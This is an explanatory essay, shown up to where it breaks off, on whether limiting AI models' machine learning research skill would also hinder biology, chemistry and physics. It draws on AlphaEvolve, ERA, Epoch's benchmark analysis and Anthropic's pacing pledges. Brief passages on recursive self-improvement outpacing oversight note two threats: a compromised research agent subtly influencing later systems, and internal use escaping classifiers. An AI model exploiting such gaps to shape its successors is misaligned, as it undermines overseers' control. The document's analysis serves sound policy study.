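# Can limits on machine learning research ability spare AI for other sciences?

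## What would be limited, and what is meant to be spared?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at a given time, such as the newest Claude models from Anthropic or GPT models from OpenAI. The same model can take requests from every field. Suppose a research group asks it to plan a protein experiment. The model proposes which positions in an enzyme to change, how many variants to order, which controls to run and how to interpret the measurements. Then an engineer at the company that built the model asks it to speed up the training of its successor. The model reads the training code, finds that the chips sit idle while they wait for data, rewrites that part and runs a short test to check that the successor still learns as well. Some people want to bar models from work like speeding up training while still allowing work like planning the protein experiment.

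Machine learning research is the work of producing better AI. A modern model is a very large collection of numbers, which its developer adjusts over weeks or months of computation until the model answers well. Researchers look for ways to make that process cheaper or its result better. They come up with an idea, such as a different mix of training data or a new way of rewarding good answers, write the code for it, and try it on a small model. After studying the results, they either drop the idea or test it at a larger scale. Machine learning research ability is how well an AI system can come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and analyze results. A system can be good at writing code but poor at coming up with ideas. The other sciences, here mainly biology, chemistry and physics, have aims other than better AI but use many of the same skills.

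### Why single out machine learning research?

The argument starts from what the work produces. A chemist who uses AI to find a drug may save many lives, but the AI is no better at finding the next drug. An engineer who uses AI to improve AI gets an AI that is better at research and can work on the version after it. If that version is also better at machine learning research, the next improvement comes sooner. This process, in which AI helps build better AI that then helps more, is called recursive self-improvement.

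An invented example shows why the loop worries people. Suppose a company needs 12 months to produce a new generation of models, and each generation makes the research one and a half times as fast. The next generation then takes 8 months, the one after that a little over 5, and the following one about 3.6. If the first generation takes T months and each one speeds up research by a factor of k, the total is T(1 + 1/k + 1/k² + …) = Tk/(k − 1). Here the total never exceeds 36 months, however many generations follow. This depends on k staying above 1. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if researchers wait for chips rather than for ideas, k falls towards 1 and the company is back to one generation a year. Progress in other sciences mostly doesn't speed up further progress in this way. Some physics and chemistry does, by leading to better chips that train better models, but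 that route goes through factories and takes years.

Speed is a concern because the people who check these systems work at a human pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the loop "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", and he asked for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up. Another reason for a limit is that faults can pass from one AI system to the next, whereas a flawed drug harms the people who take it but does not pass its flaw to the next drug. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that AI agents doing research in a laboratory have an insider's access to its code, data and models, so anyone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later systems.

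People in this debate use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses, and what a limit would forbid depends on which is meant. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that some companies mean any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others mean AI that does the job entirely on its own. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used the narrow sense, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor, and said "We are not there yet". Three months later Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Both statements can be true, since he was describing AI's growing part in the work. The wide sense is more useful for judging a limit, with "full" kept for the case without human involvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that the wide sort has gone on for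 years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. He thought that attempts to have AI models train and improve new systems had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. A limit on full recursive self-improvement would still allow all of this, while a limit on the wide sort would restrict the daily work of every AI laboratory.

Most of the available figures on how much of that work AI now does come from the laboratories themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, and Anthropic said that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is easy to count, but these figures don't measure who had the idea or who decided that the experiment was worth running.

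In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the research AI performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between AI and people. None of it reached AL5. Anthropic derived these numbers from its own Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the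 lack of a standard method in the field and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The rise is stronger evidence than the level, provided that Anthropic rated February and August in the same way.

The one outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which worked largely as an assistant to researchers who remained in control. The estimate deserves some caution because the scores come from Anthropic's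 version of a public index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. The coverage also reports that employees with the best internal model felt about twelve times as productive, but this figure rests on informal Slack polls and interviews. Less evidence is available for the rest of the industry. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting from the frontier laboratories on how much of their work AI performs, and no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda.

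### Three places to put the limit

Barring AI from advancing machine learning could mean changing the model, changing what it will answer, or setting a rule for the people who run it.

To limit a model's ability, the developer trains it so that it cannot do machine learning research well. For example, the developer might leave papers and code about training large models out of the training data (data filtering), or train the finished model further until it loses that knowledge and keeps the rest (unlearning). Such a model does poor work when anyone, including the company's own engineers, asks it to speed up its successor's training. No password or permission restores the ability.

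With a limit on replies, the model keeps its ability, but the developer blocks or weakens its help. The usual tool would be a safety classifier, a separate program that checks requests or answers and flags those in a forbidden category. When it flags the engineer's afternoon request as machine learning research, the system either refuses or passes the request to a less capable model (a fallback). If the company puts the classifier only on the product it sells, its own staff can still use the same model without it. That is a large gap here, because the models behind the acceleration that METR measured were unreleased and used inside Anthropic.

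A limit on use forbids people to apply a model to building better AI, but leaves the model and its answers unchanged. The ban can be a law or a company's own policy. Anthropic adopted a small one on 30 November 2026. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, quotes the company's promise that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not apply that model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI ...". Read literally, the promise lets the new model plan protein experiments from its first day. It covers only the new model, so older ones can carry on with AI research in the meantime. The wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on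 AI*. Häggström, who wants the race stopped altogether, finds 14 days almost absurd. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of the runaway from the danger point, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks.

The three limits would treat a harder request than the engineer's differently. Suppose a biologist has measured the stability of a few thousand proteins and wants help training a small neural network to predict the rest. She isn't trying to improve AI. Under a limit on ability, she gets poor help whatever her purpose, because the developer has removed the model's skill at training networks. Under a limit on replies, the result depends on how the classifier sorts the text of her request. If it blocks her when the developer meant to allow such work, that is a false positive. Under a limit on use like Anthropic's, which depends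 on the aim of the research, she may go ahead because hers is aimed at proteins. Such requests are not unusual, since much work in other sciences now involves training models.

### Two costs to the other sciences

The biologist's poor help and her blocked request are examples of collateral loss, which is ability or help lost in fields that the limit was not meant to affect. Other scientists would notice it immediately, because a tool that had worked for them would work less well or refuse the job. A developer could also measure this loss, at least in principle, by giving the limited and unlimited models the same chemistry problems or by counting the legitimate requests that a classifier blocks.

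The other loss is that a limit that works will slow the improvement of AI, so better models that biology, chemistry and physics would have used will arrive late or never. Tests of today's models can't measure this loss, because scientists keep the tools they already have. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which presumably depends on models nobody has built yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that he left biology for AI because he thought AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up biomedical research. He also describes what delay can mean, since his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later.

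In the autumn, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on its safeguards, according to The Straits Times. Biologists kept the help they already had, but those who would have used the next model will presumably wait longer for it. The delay does not depend on any judgement about which requests count as machine learning research.

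The debate often treats collateral loss and delay as one problem, but collateral loss depends on how accurate the limit is, while delay depends on how much it slows AI. A limit that removed only machine learning research ability would cause no collateral loss, but other sciences would still have to wait longer for better models. A crude limit that failed to slow AI could block biologists' requests today without delaying the next generation of models. So a low count of wrongly blocked requests doesn't show that cures will arrive on time, and a forecast of slower cures doesn't show that a filter is inaccurate. Supporters of the limit would gladly eliminate collateral loss, but they want the delay. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on safety work, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

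## Which skills do machine learning research and other sciences share?

How well a limit can block machine learning research without hindering other sciences depends on how much they have in common. Suppose a biologist wants a small protein that binds a virus's surface protein tightly enough to keep the virus out of cells, and an engineer at an AI company wants to train a language model for less money without making it worse. Both get help from the same frontier model throughout their projects.

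### Two projects, stage by stage

Both projects start with a literature search. For the biologist, the model looks up the shape of the viral protein and earlier attempts to block it. For the engineer, it collects papers on cheaper training. In both cases, it has to find the relevant work, notice when two groups measured different things under the same name, and be cautious about results that nobody has repeated.

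Forming a hypothesis takes more specialised knowledge. The model might suggest to the biologist that changing five positions at the rim of the contact surface will make the protein bind more tightly, which requires knowing how amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, attract and repel each other. It might suggest to the engineer that a third of the training text nearly repeats the rest, so leaving it out would save computing time without reducing quality. That requires some knowledge of what models learn from repetition. The habit of turning a vague aim into a claim that an experiment could refute carries over from one project to the other.

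The experimental designs seem similar too. The biologist needs a set of variants, the unchanged protein for comparison, a protein that should not bind at all, and repeats of each measurement. The engineer trains small models with and without the repeated text, using the same amount of computing for each, and repeats every run from several random starting points because two runs of the same code give slightly different results.

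The model can write the biologist's protocol but cannot carry it out. The biologist's colleagues order DNA, grow the variants in bacteria, purify them and measure them, which takes weeks. The engineer's experiment is code, so the model can write it, launch it, fix it when it crashes and read the result, perhaps on the same day.

To analyze either experiment, an AI has to fit constants to noisy data points, put error bars on them and judge whether a variant differs from its control by more than chance. In the simplest binding experiment, the share of the viral protein that the new protein occupies at concentration c is c/(c + K), where K is the concentration at which that share is one half. A smaller K means tighter binding. In the training experiment, a model's error tends to fall as a + b/Nᵖ, where N is the amount of computing and a, b and p are constants.

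Finally, both the biologist and the engineer have to decide what to do next. The biologist chooses between another round of variants and a different part of the virus. The engineer has to guess whether an efficiency gain on a small model will hold in one a thousand times larger, and a wrong guess could waste months of time on expensive chips.

| Stage | Shared | Partly shared | Specific to machine learning |
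|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the literature | Finding, comparing and doubting papers | Following the mathematics of learning algorithms | Interpreting the records of earlier large training runs |
| Forming a hypothesis | Turning an aim into a testable claim | Statistical theory | Knowing how large models learn |
| Designing the experiment | Controls, repeats, sample size | Testing cheaply before testing at full cost | Choosing small models whose results predict those of large ones |
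| Running it | Writing and repairing ordinary code | Fast code for particular chips; using many machines at once | Keeping one training run going across thousands of chips |
| Analysing data | Fitting curves, error bars, finding mistakes | Training small networks to make predictions | Recognising from the error curve that a large run is going wrong |
| Deciding what next | Weighing cost against likely gain | Judging whether a small test carries over to the real case | Judging which training ideas will scale |

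Other descriptions of research divide it in much the same way. *AI in Science*, by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), uses four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. It models the productivity of science as ω = αβγδ, with one factor for each stage, so a stage that AI can't help with limits overall productivity. The formula isn't specific to any field.

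### What each kind of research has to itself

A precise limit would have to target the skills in the right-hand column of the table, such as distributed training. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split the model and its data across thousands of chips, which exchange results at every step. One slow connection can delay all the chips. The engineer has to decide which part goes where, schedule useful computation during the waits, and restart from a saved copy when a chip fails.

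Writing low-level code for chips, known as kernels, is a specialized skill. Most of the work in training a model is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), and moving the numbers can take longer than multiplying them. A good kernel cuts each matrix into tiles that suit the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix, the memory that neighbouring operations need and the quirks of the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

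Some skills come mostly from experience, such as knowing what a sudden jump in the error means three weeks into a training run, or judging which ideas will work at scale. Many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and few people outside the big laboratories can afford to find out which.

Writing fast code for chips is also useful outside machine learning. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using the AI system AlphaEvolve to speed up encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, on the same Google chips that train AI models. Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses AlphaEvolve to generate kernels for its supercomputing work, according to Google Cloud. Simulations in physics and chemistry also run across many machines at once. Other scientists could most easily do without knowledge of large training runs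 and a sense of what will scale, but that leaves few skills to limit.

Other sciences differ from machine learning research mainly in their dependence on the world outside the computer. A protein has to be made before anyone can measure it, a drug trial takes years, and some questions come with very few data. Agrawal and colleagues contrast data-rich biology with physics, where the anomalies that might point to new theory are sparse, and they expect human judgement to stay indispensable where data are thin. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, similarly concludes that automation goes further where a computer can run the work and check it quickly than in fields that depend on physical experiments or slow confirmation.

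A general improvement in the shared skills would speed up machine learning research more than the biology that a limit is supposed to protect. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI cuts the thinking and coding in each project from ten days to one. If a machine learning experiment takes two days, the whole project shrinks from twelve days to three, making research four times as fast. If a biology experiment takes thirty days, the project shrinks from forty days to thirty-one, making research about 30% faster. The gap narrows when machine learning experiments are also slow, as with a full-size training run.

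### One system on both sides

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the best-documented case of a single system that serves both machine learning research and other sciences. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that improves computer programs by trial and error. The user supplies a working program, however crude, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate program and scores it.

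The system then picks a promising program from its database, adds a few others as examples, and sends them with their scores to a language model, which proposes changes to the code. In the 2025 version, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced many suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer, better ones. AlphaEvolve applies each change, runs the new program through easy tests and then harder ones, and stores the good results for the next round. It keeps programs of different types in the database so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. Only the evaluator, the starting program and the background information given to the model need to change from one field to the next.

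On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. In one of the improvements, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in eleven dimensions without overlapping, up from the previous best of 592.

The best-known result is about multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. The school method takes 4³ = 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Its starting program searched for such methods by gradual adjustment, much as a developer trains a neural network. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve replaced the rule that makes the adjustments, chose smaller starting values, added noise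 and rewrote the measure of error, all of which machine learning engineers do routinely. A model without those skills would presumably have been worse at this piece of mathematics.

AlphaEvolve also improved Google's own computing. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's whole fleet. It also simplified an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's chip for AI, though other design software later found the same improvement independently. For Gemini's training, AlphaEvolve searched for better ways to divide matrices into tiles, testing each idea on real chips. The resulting rule made an important kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Days of automated search replaced several months of engineers' work. Novikov and colleagues point out that Gemini was thereby optimising its own training.

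These two percentages imply that the kernel accounts for only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is also far from a runaway loop. For the invented company with 12-month generations, it would make k, the speed-up per generation, about 1.01 at most. But when the team replaced the mix of language models with a single small one, the search for matrix methods did worse. A better Gemini therefore makes AlphaEvolve better, both at improving Gemini's training and at its other tasks.

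By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had more uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing data, which led to 30% fewer errors in finding genetic variants, and that it found circuits for simulating molecules on a quantum computer with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. The chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to train and run its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google also regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its next TPUs. Several of the gains for science came from improving a machine learning model that scientists use.

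Google or its customers supplied all of these figures, and companies seldom announce the problems on which a tool failed. The human share of the work is also easy to underrate. Google DeepMind's original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the team set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, experts spent many months finding out which hidden constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also can't handle problems whose solutions a program can't score. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside its scope. It could help the biologist choose variants if someone wrote a good simulator, but it could not measure them.

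AlphaEvolve used much the same skill to speed up Gemini's training and Schrödinger's chemistry models, though people asked it to improve a different program in each case. A limit on that skill would therefore affect both jobs.

### Research agents in machine learning and biology

AlphaEvolve improves a program that a person has already written. Other developers build research agents, which let a language model work through many steps with tools, and aim to cover the whole project. The best known for machine learning is The AI Scientist. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it proposes ideas within a chosen subfield, drops those too close to published work, writes and runs the experiments, plots the results, writes the paper and reviews it.

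With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, where reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 on average, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. However, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had picked the most promising output at each stage. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers would have been accepted at the main conference. Yamada and colleagues also found that stronger underlying models wrote better papers. The AI Scientist runs only computer experiments, though the team thinks the same approach could work with automated chemistry laboratories.

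AI systems have done worse on other tests. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six research systems the outlines of eight prize-winning machine learning papers. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 papers that qualified for review. Human experts then read those ten and noted invented or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. Most of the systems ran on long-outdated models from the generation of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The cheapest system did better with the human reviewers than the most expensive, which had processed 38 times as much input text.

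AI agents for biology have much in common with those for machine learning research. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents worked on 24 biomedical tasks, including drug discovery, protein engineering and medical image interpretation. Each task required training a model on data. For comparison, the researchers adapted Autoresearch, a loop that edits and tests machine learning experiments, to the same tasks. So a research loop could be used in biology without a new language model. The imaging tasks were the hardest because they required training larger models.

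The two fields also have similar tests. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) mentions PaperBench, in which agents reproduce machine learning papers, and ClaroAI-Bench, in which they reproduce biomedical studies from real data and code. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) draws its tasks from 20 published benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) on subjects such as proteins, RNA, chemical mixtures and cosmology. These benchmarks resemble tests of machine learning research partly because their makers chose problems that a computer can set and mark. Comparisons based on them leave out laboratory work, where biologists and machine learning engineers have the least in common.

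Even so, AI agents do better in some sciences than in others. *NatureBench* (2026) tested whether ten coding agents could match the results of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Their combined success rate was 60.0% in relational reasoning, 37.5% in protein biology, 35.5% in the study of cells' molecules, 26.9% in physical modelling, 18.2% in molecular design and 17.9% in biomedical modelling. The order was much the same for all ten agents, which could mean that they share strengths and weaknesses or just that some of the published results are harder to match.

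The scores themselves may also be misleading. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) argues that most tests of scientific agents grade only what an agent produced, not how it got there. Two agents with equal scores may have used quite different abilities, and an agent that scores well in both biology and machine learning may have used a different ability in each.

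### Do the scores rise together?

If two kinds of work require the same skills, models that are good at one should be good at the other. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using the rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (The last two figures are swapped in Epoch's notes on method, but the gap is small either way.) So a model that beats another at coding will usually beat it at mathematics.

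The categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the figures don't compare machine learning research with biology. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* comes a little closer to such a comparison. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of all the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the difference between models. That sum captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 0.29 for a programming test, and 0.26 for WeirdML, in which models write machine learning code for unusual data. Science questions and machine learning tasks therefore have similar weights in the common factor.

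Most of the remaining variation looked like noise, with one borderline exception. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. High-scoring models were good at working through tasks with tools and weaker at vision and mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That suggests a developer can make a model relatively better at one kind of work, although the effect is small compared with the general factor.

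Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites Burnell and colleagues, who found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and Ilic, who found one. Epoch's index of overall capability can't settle the question because its method, as described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places every model and benchmark on a single scale from the start. A good fit shows that one number summarises the scores well, but not necessarily that one ability produces them.

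Differences in model age also make it harder to tell whether two benchmarks measure shared skills. Epoch warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart would probably rank similarly even on a spelling test and a chemistry test. Some pairs of benchmarks also have as few as five models in common.

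### What would show that one skill depends on the other?

If five models released half a year apart scored 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 in chemistry and 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 in machine learning research, the rank correlation would be 1. But the scores could rise together even if training in one subject didn't help with the other, because the developer might have bought new exercises in both before every release. Chemistry scores could then keep rising if the developer stopped buying the machine learning exercises.

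Epoch calls these two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In the contingent world, each ability has to be developed separately, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for the work. The scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world and the heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. The spending isn't proof, because training on one subject might still help with others.

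If the overlap in skills is deep, a model that is poor at the engineer's project will also be poor at the biologist's, so limiting machine learning research ability will unavoidably reduce ability in other sciences. If the overlap is contingent, a developer could leave out the machine learning exercises and lose little else. The two projects suggest a mixture, with a broad common base of reading, coding and statistics and a smaller amount of specialized knowledge.

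Researchers could test this by removing a skill from a trained model, or adding one, and seeing which other skills change. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) added a skill within machine learning. GPT-5 invented 1,000 research topics, found a real dataset for each, and wrote starting code and a scoring program. After automatic repairs, 555 of the tasks worked, and GPT-5 attempted each of them up to 256 times. The team then trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of small open models, to imitate about 17,000 of the better attempts, including the debugging along the way.

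The trained models did better on tests they had not practised. On MLGym, a collection of machine learning tasks, the average score rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9% for the three sizes. On MLAgentBench, another collection, the largest model's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420. The middle one's rose from 0.044 to 0.215, but its results varied between test runs by more than that gain. Every test concerned machine learning, though Cai and colleagues describe the improvement as "robust out-of-domain generalization". The results show that practice on some machine learning problems helps with others, but not whether it would help with a task in another science, such as designing a protein.

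A fuller version of the experiment would train one copy of a model on machine learning research tasks, a second on biology tasks and a third on the same amount of unrelated material, then test all three in both fields. If the first copy beat the third at biology, leaving out machine learning training would make a model worse at biology, and the experiment would measure by how much. If training on biology alone also made a model better at machine learning research, a developer who left out every machine learning exercise would still produce a model with some of the ability that the limit was meant to exclude.

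## How much work in other sciences is itself machine learning?

Many biologists, chemists and physicists now share machine learning engineers' skills and do the same kind of work. Someone who builds or trains a machine learning model to answer a question in another science is doing scientific machine learning. Their code, error curves and crashes can look just like those of someone trying to improve a chatbot. Running a model that someone else has finished is a different activity, and much of the disagreement over how far machine learning has spread in science comes from confusing the two.

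### Proteins, atoms and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts it from the order of the amino acids.

AlphaFold begins by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one is more likely to survive if a change at the other compensates for it. AlphaFold then fills two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of positions. A network of 48 blocks revises both tables, one block after another. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so each block corrects the entry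 for every pair using all the possible third positions. The last part of the network turns the tables into coordinates for the atoms, and the whole network runs several more times on its own output.

DeepMind trained this network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. The archive was small for machine learning, so the team had the network predict shapes for about 350,000 more proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained the network again on a mixture of measured and predicted shapes.

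The archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold and the insight about sequence positions that change together came from biology. Designing the network's blocks, choosing the measure of error and training the network on its own predictions were machine learning research. Most biologists who use AlphaFold do none of this, since they only enter a protein sequence and get back a predicted structure.

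Chemists have a similar division of labour in models of the forces between atoms. To simulate a molecule, a computer moves its atoms in tiny time steps, and at each step it needs the force on every atom. Quantum mechanics supplies accurate forces, but in the usual method, density functional theory, twice as many atoms take roughly eight times as long. So chemists run the slow calculation on a few thousand small arrangements of atoms and train a neural network to imitate it. The network estimates the energy E as a sum of contributions, one from each atom and its near neighbours, and the force on atom i is the slope of that energy, Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ, where rᵢ is the atom's position. Training adjusts the network to make

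w₁(E − E*)² + w₂ Σ|Fᵢ − Fᵢ*|²

as small as possible, where the starred values come from the slow calculation and w₁ and w₂ set how much each kind of error counts.

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and people who design neural networks to predict that energy spend much of their effort building this in. They then often train several copies, run a simulation, and do the slow quantum calculation for the arrangements of atoms on which the copies disagree. They use chemical knowledge to choose the arrangements and to check the simulation against real measurements. The rest of the work is machine learning, including the fourfold speed-up that Schrödinger got from AlphaEvolve.

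Weather forecasting has gone further. Forecasters traditionally solve equations for the movement of air on a grid covering the Earth. GraphCast, a 2023 model from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead, then repeats the step from its own predictions until it reaches ten days. Small errors grow along such a chain, so its developers trained it first on single steps and then on chains of up to twelve. It beat the leading conventional European forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Nearly everything the team did was machine learning, but the training data, 39 years of reconstructed weather, came from a conventional physics model combined with observations.

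Particle physicists usually do less of the machine learning themselves. They simulate collisions, train a network to identify which particle produced a spray of debris, and then spend much of their time finding where the simulation differs from the real detector.

### A system that writes scientists' models

Specialist teams needed years to build AlphaFold and GraphCast. Google has since built Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system that automates much of this kind of work on smaller problems. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes ERA and defines empirical software as programs meant to score highly on some measure of quality, such as how closely a forecast matches what happened.

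ERA works in a loop like AlphaEvolve's, with a language model, mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash in these experiments, rewriting programs that ERA scores by the scientist's rule. To decide which program to rewrite next, ERA gives each one the value

r + c · (1/n) · √N / (1 + v)

and picks the highest. Here r reflects how the program ranks among the n written so far, N is the total number of visits, and v counts visits to that program and its descendants. The constant c, which the team set to 1, fixes how adventurous the search is. A good program gets chosen often, but each visit raises v and shrinks its bonus, so the search can return to a branch it had neglected. Progress usually levels off after 300 to 1,000 programs. Users can also give ERA a summary of a published method to implement, or have it combine two methods.

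The team developed ERA on 16 practice machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, in which entrants predict values or categories from a table of data. They used these competitions to set c and to choose this design, which scored best of the many they tried. Then they ran ERA on six problems from science and engineering.

| Field | Task | Result | What the best programs were |
|---|---|---|---|
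| Genomics | Remove differences between laboratories from measurements of single cells | 40 methods beat every published one on a public leaderboard, the best by 14% | A combination of two existing statistical methods |
| Public health | Forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US | Average error score of 26, against 29 for the official combined forecast | Often hybrids of a simple average or trend with another model |
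| Forecasting in general | Extend many kinds of data series | Beat the whole leaderboard of May 2025 with a separate program for each dataset | Mostly combinations of decision trees |
| Satellite images | Label every pixel | Slightly better than the previous best | Neural networks already trained on ordinary photographs |
| Neuroscience | Predict the activity of over 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish | Beat all earlier models | A new forecasting model |
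| Mathematics | Calculate difficult integrals | Solved 17 of 19 on which the standard routine failed | A numerical method |

Of the six tasks, only the integrals involve no learning from data. ERA would presumably have done worse at the other five if Google had first removed Gemini's skill at machine learning.

The COVID-19 result is retrospective and needs some caution, because ERA used the hospital data as they stood in May 2025, while the competing teams had forecast each week with the data they had at the time. A year later, Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, reported that ERA's forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and the respiratory virus RSV ranked at or near the top of the public leaderboards. They also described a model that uses a weather satellite to estimate carbon dioxide in the air every ten minutes, whereas the satellite built to measure it returns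 to each place every 16 days. All of these results come from Google, but outside scientists can now begin to check them, because in May 2026 the company started giving them access to a tool built on ERA and AlphaEvolve.

Aygün and colleagues themselves distinguish improving a predictive model from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes and theories. Like AlphaEvolve, ERA also needs a score that a computer can calculate, and a chemist who wants to know why a reaction works has no such score.

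### Counting the papers

Estimates of how much science uses machine learning range from under 1% to well over 10%, mostly because researchers count different things. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, but the count goes back to 1980, when almost none did. Since then the share has grown about elevenfold in geology and 52-fold in biology.

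A figure for a single recent year is more useful. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, used a language model to list the methods in papers' abstracts. Among 2024 papers that reported any method, the share that used AI is in the first column of figures below. Abstracts often leave methods out, so the team also compared abstracts with full texts for about 348,000 papers published in the journal *PLOS ONE* over two decades.

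| Domain | All journals, 2024, abstracts | *PLOS ONE*, abstracts | *PLOS ONE*, full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | 2.4% | 11.2% |

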